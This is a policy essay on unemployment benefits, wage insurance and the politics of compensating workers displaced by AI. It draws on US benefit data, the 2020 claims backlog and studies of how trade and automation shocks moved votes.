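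Part of the explanation is harmless, since employers were laying off few people. Rugaber (2026), in *Number of people seeking unemployment aid ticks higher yet still low historically*, found no sign that AI had increased layoffs, though some companies may be putting off hiring while they adopt it. Unemployment has also come back down since the winter, and Berger (2026) notes in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that the November rate was the lowest since January 2025.

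Time limits on benefits also leave some unemployed people without help. When firms hire few people, those already out of work stay out longer, and 27.1% of unemployed Americans had been searching for six months or more, according to *A frozen job market means nobody's getting laid off* (Hartman, 2026). Regular benefits run out by then in most states, and sixteen states end them sooner. About 36% of recipients exhaust their benefits, according to the Department of Labor.

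State rules affect how many unemployed people draw benefits. During 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.9 percentage points in both Oregon and Florida, but the number of people drawing benefits rose by 17.9% in Oregon and fell by 12.8% in Florida, which limits benefits to 12 weeks.

Low coverage also undermines triggers based on how many people draw benefits, such as the rule in the earlier version of Wyden's bill that requires 5% of a state's labour force to be drawing them. If 59% of the unemployed receive benefits, as in Minnesota, a state reaches that level at an unemployment rate of about 8.5%. At the national share of 24%, unemployment would have to reach 21%. Coverage rises when layoffs do, so the real figure would be lower, but the states with the lowest coverage would still qualify last. The conditions based on the unemployment rate itself are much more reliable.

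Some eligible people never apply. St. Louis Fed researchers found that between 1996 and 2016 the share of eligible workers who took up benefits ranged from 44.6% to 88.3% across states. Low benefits and tedious forms discourage applications. Traub cites a Minneapolis Fed estimate that applications would rise by 13% if everyone put off by paperwork applied. New Jersey rewrote its form in plain language and removed a fifth of the questions, and the average time to complete it fell from more than three hours to 28 minutes.

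States can also disqualify people after they apply. From 2007 to 2011, states rejected about 4 in 100 weekly claims because the claimant did not meet the rules on being available for work and looking for it. After several states tightened those rules, the rate rose to 7 in 100, and to more than 15 in 100 in the ten strictest states. The Trump administration's proposal to require more job searches each week would probably have the same effect.

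### Does it matter why the job disappeared?

In November 2026, announced job cuts rose by 71% from the month before. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts the announcements, said that Procter & Gamble and Allstate had "alluded to, if not explicitly tied" large cuts to AI, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). If Congress had created a special benefit for people displaced by AI, an official would now have to decide whether a company's allusion to AI was enough for its laid-off workers to qualify.

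The plainest reason to limit extra weeks of benefits to workers displaced by AI is cost. About 5.3 million Americans drew regular unemployment benefits in 2025. Giving 13 extra weeks to the 36% who run out, at the average of $492 a week, would cost about $12 billion a year. If AI displaced 1.1 million people a year, as in the ten-year version of McKinsey's estimate, and the same proportion ran out, extra weeks for them alone would cost $2.5 billion. Supporters can also argue that fairness requires it, because someone whose occupation has collapsed loses more, and for longer, than someone whose employer had a bad quarter, so equal benefits leave them worse off.

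Finally, firms that profit from AI could finance a fund for the people it displaces, much as American coal companies have paid a tax on each ton since 1978 to support miners disabled by black lung disease. The coal fund has had to borrow from the Treasury for most of its life, which is discouraging, although coal was a shrinking industry and AI is a growing one. The program is a more useful precedent for proving eligibility. Proving that coal dust had ruined a particular miner's lungs was so hard that Congress wrote a presumption into the law. A miner with at least 15 years of underground work and a disabling lung condition qualifies unless somebody shows another cause.

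TAA had no such shortcut. To link a layoff to imports, investigators might have to survey the firm's customers about whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. After Congress widened the rules in 2009, decisions often took months. Hyman's comparison of lenient and strict investigators shows that a laid-off worker's support depended partly on which investigator handled the case.

AI would be harder to trace than imports. If an insurer buys AI software for its claims office, keeps the claims staff and dismisses its marketing team to pay for the software, it is unclear whether AI displaced the marketers. The employer would also hold the evidence and have reasons to distort it. A company that wants to impress investors may credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway, while a company that would owe a levy for AI layoffs will give another reason. Since March 2025, New York State has asked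 employers who file notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if AI or automation is a cause, and in the early months none did.

Benefits paid regardless of why someone is out of work avoid these problems, which is why Gimbel and the Economic Policy Institute prefer them. But most of the money goes to people AI has not affected, and the benefits still don't reach the accounting graduate unless the government also drops the work-history requirement.

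Targeting could still partly work if the rules presumed that AI caused the job losses in shrinking occupations. Everyone who lost a job would get the ordinary benefit at once, without questions. Those whose occupation had lost, say, 10% of its jobs nationally in two years would also get extra weeks of benefits or wage insurance. Some would qualify because interest rates or fashion had shrunk their occupation, but that error seems tolerable, since their old jobs have gone too. Statistics for small occupations are unreliable, but officials would not have to determine why an employer cut jobs.

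### The American backlog of 2020

In the week ending 21 March 2020, 3.3 million Americans filed new claims, about twelve times as many as the week before. More than 6 million filed the week after. State offices had little money and few staff to handle this, partly because federal grants for running the system follow the number of claims, and unemployment had been falling for a decade. They are in the same position in 2026, with new claims at 181,000 in late November, the lowest since 1969.

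Several states ran their systems on software from the 1970s and 1980s, and New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew the programming language COBOL. Congress would have preferred a supplement tied to each worker's wage, but it settled on a flat $600 a week, largely because many state computers could not calculate anything else.

The share of first payments that arrived within three weeks fell from more than nine in ten to about half by June 2020. For the standard worker, an eight-week delay means going without $4,600 in benefits. The money usually arrives eventually, but too late to pay the rent on time.

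The new programme for the self-employed was slower still, and the average state took more than five weeks to make its first payment. It was also the easiest to defraud, because applicants could at first declare their past income without documents. Criminals used stolen identities to apply in several states at once. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15%, of all pandemic unemployment benefits.

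States struggled to pay benefits both quickly and accurately because they had no quick way to check what an applicant had earned. American employers report each worker's wages to the state only once a quarter, and freelancers report their income to the tax office once a year.

### Building a scheme in a hurry

Britain had better records in 2020 because employers already reported pay to the tax office each payday. The government announced its furlough scheme on 20 March, opened it to claims a month later and paid employers within six working days. For the self-employed, officials calculated grants from past tax returns and invited those who qualified to claim from 13 May. Anyone who had become self-employed too recently to have filed a return got no grant. The tax office later put error and fraud in both schemes at about 5%.

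Canada moved faster, with fewer checks. On 6 April it opened a flat benefit of C$2,000 every four weeks, less than two weeks after announcing it, and paid people based on their own declaration that they qualified. Officials then spent years trying to recover money from some who had not qualified. The US tax authority, which already had many people's bank details, sent its first round of stimulus payments about two weeks after Congress approved them.

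Automatic systems can also do harm quickly. Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's fortnightly earnings by spreading their annual income evenly across the year, then accused hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients of having been overpaid. Someone who had worked for six months and been unemployed for six appeared to have hidden income while on benefits. The government eventually abandoned the debts and repaid the money. Michigan had a smaller failure from 2013 to 2015, when it used software to accuse tens of thousands of claimants of fraud. A later review found that 93% of the cases it checked were wrong. Payroll records have to be monthly to be useful for this, and a person should check each case before the government takes money back.

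A government could probably create a simple cash payment within weeks of a shock. Programmes that require judgements about individuals take much longer, as East Germany's training and job creation schemes did. An AI shock may develop more slowly than a pandemic, leaving more time to respond, but it may also be harder to recognise, and legislators rarely create programmes for problems they still disagree about.

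Monthly payroll reporting is the most useful system to set up beforehand, because every design could use it. Offices could verify claims in minutes instead of waiting for former employers to reply. Wage insurance would also be close to automatic. Once the standard worker's first pay slip from a $42,000 job arrived, the tax office could see the drop from $60,000 and pay $750 a month without an application, so even workers who had not heard of the scheme would be paid.

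The accounting graduate would still be left out, because she has never been on a payroll. Denmark covers graduates like her by getting students to sign up before they need the money, and other countries could do something similar through universities or student loan offices.

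## Which designs keep political support?

A scheme that pays the right people on time still needs voters to fund it for years. Governments face two political risks. Displaced workers and their neighbours may turn against trade, technology or the government despite the benefits, and everyone else may tire of paying once the alarm has passed. A design can handle one of these risks well and the other badly.

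### How job losses moved votes

Chinese imports hit some places much harder than others, which lets researchers study how job losses affect votes. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compares 3,107 American counties by how much Chinese imports had grown in the industries that employed local people. It uses the presidential elections of 2000, 2008 and 2016, when no sitting president was running. By 2008 the Republican share of the two-party vote had risen by 0.91 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. By 2016 the gap was about one point. Both estimates narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

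A percentage point can still decide a close election. The researchers calculate that if imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016, though this assumes that imports affected the result only through local vote shares.

Exposed districts moved away from the political centre in House of Representatives elections. By 2016, a more exposed district was 13 percentage points more likely than a less exposed one to have switched to a conservative Republican, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. In counties where non-Hispanic whites were not a majority, the same exposure raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 percentage points.

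Western Europe also moved to the right. Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, studied 76 general elections in 15 countries between 1988 and 2007. They compared regions of the same country by how fast Chinese imports had grown, over the two years before the vote, in the industries where local people had historically worked. Radical-right parties won about 0.7 percentage points more in a region at the 75th percentile of import growth than in one at the 25th, which is about a seventh of their average share of 5%.

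The effect was about as large among service and public-sector workers, whose jobs Chinese factories did not threaten. People seem to vote on what is happening to their area as well as to themselves. If so, benefits paid only to displaced workers would not reach many of the people whose votes the shock changed.

Robots had a similar effect. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), whom Chueri and Törnberg (2026) cite in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied voters in 13 Western European countries. They estimated how easily machines could do the jobs each person would probably have held before the robots came, because automation might already have pushed some people into different work. People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right. In the United States, one estimate is that robots cut turnout at presidential elections by about a million voters.

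Other American studies found different effects. After US trade policy towards China changed in 2000, counties at the 75th percentile of exposure to the change at first moved about 2.4 points further towards the Democrats than counties at the 25th, but the difference had disappeared by 2016. A survey that followed the same voters through three presidential elections found that layoffs caused by trade made people more protectionist but hardly affected how they voted, even in 2016.

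Layoff announcements also helped the Democrats. *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026) uses about 85,000 of the notices that American employers must file before large layoffs. It compares counties that had a sizeable announcement with similar counties in the same state that had none. The announcements lowered Republican votes by 0.32% of the adult citizen population and raised Democratic votes by 0.18%, shifting the margin by half a point. Survey data suggest that different people turned out to vote, not that voters switched parties. The shift had no detectable effect on who won.

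This last study may be the closest to an AI shock, because its results hold outside manufacturing. But the typical layoff announcement affected only about 200 people, and a single layoff differs from the slow decline of a whole industry. Imports gave voters a foreign competitor to blame. With AI, they could blame the software companies, their own employer or the government, so the direction of the swing is hard to predict. All these studies compare places or people with more and less exposure, so they can't measure a swing that happens everywhere at once.

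### Did compensation calm voters?

The most encouraging evidence comes from TAA. In Yotam Margalit's *Costly jobs* (2011), American voters punished the president more for local jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. Offshoring reduced George W. Bush's support by 0.2 to 4 points, but the effect was smaller where the government had approved more workers for TAA. Kim and Pelc's *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection* found that counties with a history of successful TAA petitions made fewer requests for protection against imports, after allowing for the size of the trade shock.

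Places that win petitions may differ in other ways, such as having better-organised unions. Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, avoid much of this problem by using the near-random assignment of petitions to investigators, as Hyman did in his study of TAA training. The law gave investigators 40 days to decide, but in 2009 they took an average of 153, and some were habitually slow. Counties whose petitions went to slower investigators gave Donald Trump a larger share of the vote in 2016.

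The effect was stronger where unions were more active, probably because members told one another about the delays. Union members in these places also came to trust the government less, while other residents did not. Late payments can therefore reduce political support as well as leave people short of rent money, at least where people hear about the delays.

Results across countries are less encouraging. Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, pooled 20 waves of an international survey. Workers exposed to technological change were more likely to vote for the mainstream left and for right-wing populists. Differences in compensation between countries had little effect on these voting patterns. Where spending and labour market rules did have an effect, they increased both kinds of voting.

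IFOW's summary of the same title explains the split by distinguishing falling income, which pushes people to the left, from falling status, which pushes them towards the populist right. Benefits make up for lost income but do little for status. This is plausible, but Gingrich's comparison measures what countries spent, not whether a particular voter received any of it.

From 2010, Britain cut working-age benefits, which cost Blackpool, a poor seaside town, more than £900 a year for each working-age adult and the City of London less than £200. The economist Thiemo Fetzer found that support for the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union, rose more in the places and among the people that the cuts hit hardest. He concluded that Remain could have won the 2016 referendum without the cuts. Leave won by 3.8 points, so Remain would have won if two in every hundred voters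 had switched from Leave. The hardest-hit places had also been declining for decades, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of the cuts. Still, Fetzer's evidence that cuts anger voters is stronger than Gingrich's evidence that extra spending calms them.

Money may not replace everything a job provides. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. Most would give up their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would keep it even if offered 120% of their salary. That share was about the same for low and high earners. Among people who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, political pessimism rose most steeply for those who valued their work for its purpose, company or prestige.

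The workers whom Jacobs classes as status-driven asked for the least to leave their jobs, typically 60% of their salary, which complicates the argument about status. More than half of them planned to start a business or find other work. They may mind losing a position less than losing the chance to win another. But the question was hypothetical, and people who have just been laid off may feel differently.

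Dynan and colleagues cite an experiment in a refugee camp that supports the idea that work has value beyond pay. Employment improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone did, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to work temporarily without pay. Of the designs for displaced workers, wage insurance and public jobs at least keep people in work. But the standard worker's $42,000 job would still be a step down from one that paid $60,000, however much the government added to the wage.

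### Which programmes survive?

A programme's survival depends partly on whom voters think it is for. The table gives six cases from different kinds of system.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What put it under pressure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security | Workers with a contribution record | The pension fund had nearly run out by 1983 | Higher payroll taxes, and a pension age rising slowly from 65 to 67 |
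| US cash aid for poor families | Families with very low incomes | Campaigns against welfare dependency in the 1990s | Time limits and a fixed budget, which inflation has since cut by about half |
| Australian unemployment payment | People with low income and few assets | The pandemic in 2020 | Roughly doubled, then cut within a year to slightly above its old level |
| British winter fuel payment | All pensioners | A budget deficit in 2024 | Limited to the poorest, then restored to most pensioners within a year |
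| US child tax credit | Nearly all families with children | The pandemic in 2021 | Raised for one year, after which the increase expired |
| TAA | Workers displaced by trade | Its authorisation lapsed | Closed to workers laid off after June 2022 |

These cases fit the idea that benefits for people seen as poor are easier to cut, though six cases are too few to prove it. Targeted programmes can still keep political support. Congress expanded the earned income tax credit, which goes only to people with low wages, in 1986, 1990 and 1993. Its recipients have jobs, so voters find it harder to call them undeserving.

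An expiry date was at least as dangerous to a programme as a means test. The larger child tax credit reached most American families and still disappeared, because Congress had approved it for only one year. TAA ended the same way. Opponents of a temporary programme only have to block its renewal, while ending a permanent one requires winning a vote to abolish it. An AI benefit created in an emergency would probably be temporary, so it would face this problem once the emergency seemed over.

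Paying into a benefit protects some programs better than others. Dynan and colleagues attribute the political strength of Social Security and Medicare to people seeing them as earned and to their going mainly to retirees. Unemployment insurance is also seen as earned, but it goes to people of working age. Nearly everyone expects to grow old, while many people with secure jobs have never expected to need unemployment benefits. Sweden, Denmark, Spain and several American states all cut unemployment insurance during or soon after a slump.

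AI may change that expectation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Konduparty reported in June 2026, 53% of Americans worried that someone in their household could lose a job to AI, with similar results across age groups and education levels. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that American workers on average put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%.

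Fear on that scale would make insurance look like a good buy. On German terms, the standard worker and the employer would together pay $3,120 over two years, and nine months without work would bring $18,000 in benefits. On average, the insurance pays out more than it costs if the chance of such a spell is above about 17%. A worker who puts the risk at 3% would expect to pay mostly for other people's benefits. Workers may well be overestimating the danger, but their votes depend on the risk they perceive.

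TAA also shows how a programme can lose its backers. Congress created it partly to win union support for freer trade. James Dorn, in *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, a critical history for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that this failed. After Congress loosened the rules in 1974, workers in heavily unionised industries used the programme mainly as income support during temporary layoffs, while their unions kept lobbying for protection. Congress restructured the programme in 1981.

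The programme did help win votes in Congress. According to *Compensating the losers* (2015), the legislators most likely to vote for more TAA money between 1980 and 2004 were free-trade supporters with many exporters in their districts. *An Empirical Analysis of Trade-Related Redistribution* (2014) examined votes on eleven trade agreements and found that the prospect of TAA money for displaced workers made the agreements easier to pass. TAA may have lapsed partly because its free-trade supporters had less reason to defend it once Congress stopped passing large trade deals.

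Something similar could happen to a fund for workers displaced by AI. Technology companies might support it while they feared strict regulation and lose interest once that threat had passed. A government can also restrict benefits more easily without changing the law when they depend on the cause of a job loss. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the chance that a TAA petition would succeed fell by about 10% in states that had voted Democratic.

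### What voters want

The broadest evidence on AI and welfare comes from the OECD's Risks that Matter survey, which covered more than 27,000 people in 27 countries in 2024. About 35% thought AI was likely to take over their job within five years, and the share was similar at every level of education. National averages ranged from about 20% in Estonia and Austria to more than half in Turkey and South Korea. The table shows approximate support for four policies, after adjusting for income, education, age and other differences.

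| Policy | People who expect AI to replace them | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on robots | 60% | 47% |
| Basic income | 55% | 50% |
| Better unemployment benefits | Nearly half | Slightly lower |
| Adult training | 53% | Over 60% |

Training is most popular with people who do not expect to need it. PYMNTS's *Retraining Emerges as Leading Response to AI Job Disruption* reports a survey in which adults in the United States and Canada preferred retraining to other responses. This fits the OECD results if most respondents felt fairly safe. People who fear for their jobs have good reason to be less enthusiastic, because a course helps later, if at all, and they need an income now.

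Respondents who thought that many people receive benefits they don't deserve were more likely to support robot taxes and training, and less likely to support unemployment benefits and basic income. In countries that already spent more on welfare, frightened workers were less keen to expand unemployment benefits or introduce a basic income, but they supported robot taxes just as strongly. So even a generous welfare state may not stop people from demanding limits on the technology.

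American opinion leans towards guaranteed work. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Dynan and colleagues report that 39% wanted a public job for anyone who asked, 31% wanted a monthly payment to every adult, and 24% were unsure. In the same survey, 67% said a world without traditional jobs would be mostly bad. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred the jobs, while consistent Democrats were more inclined towards cash.

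In a survey of just over 1,000 people in 60 countries, 52% preferred guaranteed jobs and 39% preferred guaranteed income (Perrigo 2026, *People Want Jobs, Not UBI*). The survey averaged about 17 people per country, too few to reliably measure opinion in any one of them.

People prefer jobs, but not overwhelmingly, and neither survey asked them to choose after telling them what each option would cost. Guaranteed jobs are also among the slowest designs to set up, as East Germany's experience showed. A government could start with cash and add jobs as it became able to organise them, but it would have to explain to voters why it started with the option they liked less.

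### Would professionals defend the welfare state?

In Jacobs's survey, 40% of white-collar workers feared that AI would replace them, compared with 29% of blue-collar workers. Professionals could be powerful allies of the welfare state, since they tend to vote and know how to lobby, but their support depends largely on what it offers them. Under the $500 weekly cap used earlier, a worker who had earned $150,000 a year would get 17% of their old wage, and might reasonably decide to save privately and oppose the tax.

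The OECD survey supports this doubt. People with higher incomes were less likely to favor better unemployment benefits or a basic income and more likely to favor training. But support for robot taxes did not vary with income or education, so people with different incomes who disagree about benefits could still agree to slow automation.

Some occupations have already won protection of their own. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for almost five months in 2023 and secured limits on how studios use AI. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won restrictions on port automation in a contract that took effect after a strike in 2024. In 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, which keeps the work for licensed professionals. (Supporters of the ban would say that it protects patients, and it may do both.)

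Protecting jobs is an expensive way to help workers. If AI could do the standard worker's job for $18,000 a year, keeping the worker would cost the employer or its customers an extra $42,000 a year. Three years of that would exceed the worker's entire five-year loss of $121,500. Politicians may still find protection easier to sell, because taxpayers can see the cost of compensation in the budget, while the cost of protection is hidden in prices.

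Lawyers and doctors have licences and professional bodies that influence who may do the work, but bookkeepers, marketing staff and most programmers have neither. Licensed professions will most likely protect their own work, while the others have to rely on general benefits. That would deprive the welfare state of some of its best-organised potential supporters. Higher benefit caps would give licensed professionals more reason to support general benefits, and the TAA evidence suggests that good compensation can reduce demands for protection, although the OECD survey found no such effect for robot taxes.

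Political parties have so far offered little compensation to either group. Chueri and Törnberg used AI to classify 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the proposals for responding to AI's effects on work, 55.2% concerned investment and adoption, 21.8% regulation, 20.6% training and only 2.3% compensation. The radical left advocated restrictions most strongly. The radical right joined the mainstream right in favouring adoption, even though workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties.

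Compensation may be rare because few people have lost jobs to AI yet. The subject takes up less than 1% of parliamentary speech, and many European politicians assume that existing benefits will be enough. The European Union's fund for displaced workers has €35 million for 2026 and 2027 (Schaefer, 2026, *Can Europe's social model survive AI?*). That would be €35 per person if AI displaced a million Europeans in those two years.

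### If most voters no longer paid contributions

About 163 million of America's 275 million adults have jobs, or 59%. Employment would have to fall by nearly 26 million, about one job in six, before fewer than half of adults paid payroll taxes on a wage. Finland lost that share of its jobs in the 1990s. In the harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, about 54% of adults would still be working. Workers would become a minority of voters sooner than of adults, because retired people vote more than the young.

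A contribution-based system would run out of money before it lost political support. If half of today's workers lost their jobs and each drew 60% of their old wage, everyone still employed would have to pay 60% of their wages into the fund. The money would have to come from profits, capital or consumption instead.

The effect on support for benefits is less clear. A majority living on public payments would have good reason to vote for generous ones. But they would lack the influence that workers get from being able to strike and from paying taxes that governments need. Colantone and Stanig describe a similar weakness in the bargain over trade. Politicians can promise compensation in return for open markets and later break the promise, while owners of capital can move it to countries with lower taxes. Voters in an automated economy would rely on the same kind of promise for nearly all their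 income.

They would also need a new reason to feel entitled to it. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, whose German research Dynan and colleagues cite, found that long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, while people who retired from a job felt about the same as before. They think the difference comes from social norms, since nobody expects a pensioner to work. Displaced workers with long contribution records might claim the same respect, but a 22-year-old who had never found a job could not, so the idea of an earned benefit would weaken with each generation.

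Shared ownership could take its place. When Blue Rose Research asked who should own robots and AI systems, the most popular answer was that every citizen should own an equal share. Even Trump voters preferred broad sharing to private ownership.

Alaska's oil dividend is close to this. The state owns the fund, and residents tend to see the payment as their share. In 1999 the government asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and 83% said no. When oil revenue collapsed, the governor halved the 2016 dividend anyway. Politicians have argued about its size almost every year since, but the state has never missed a payment.
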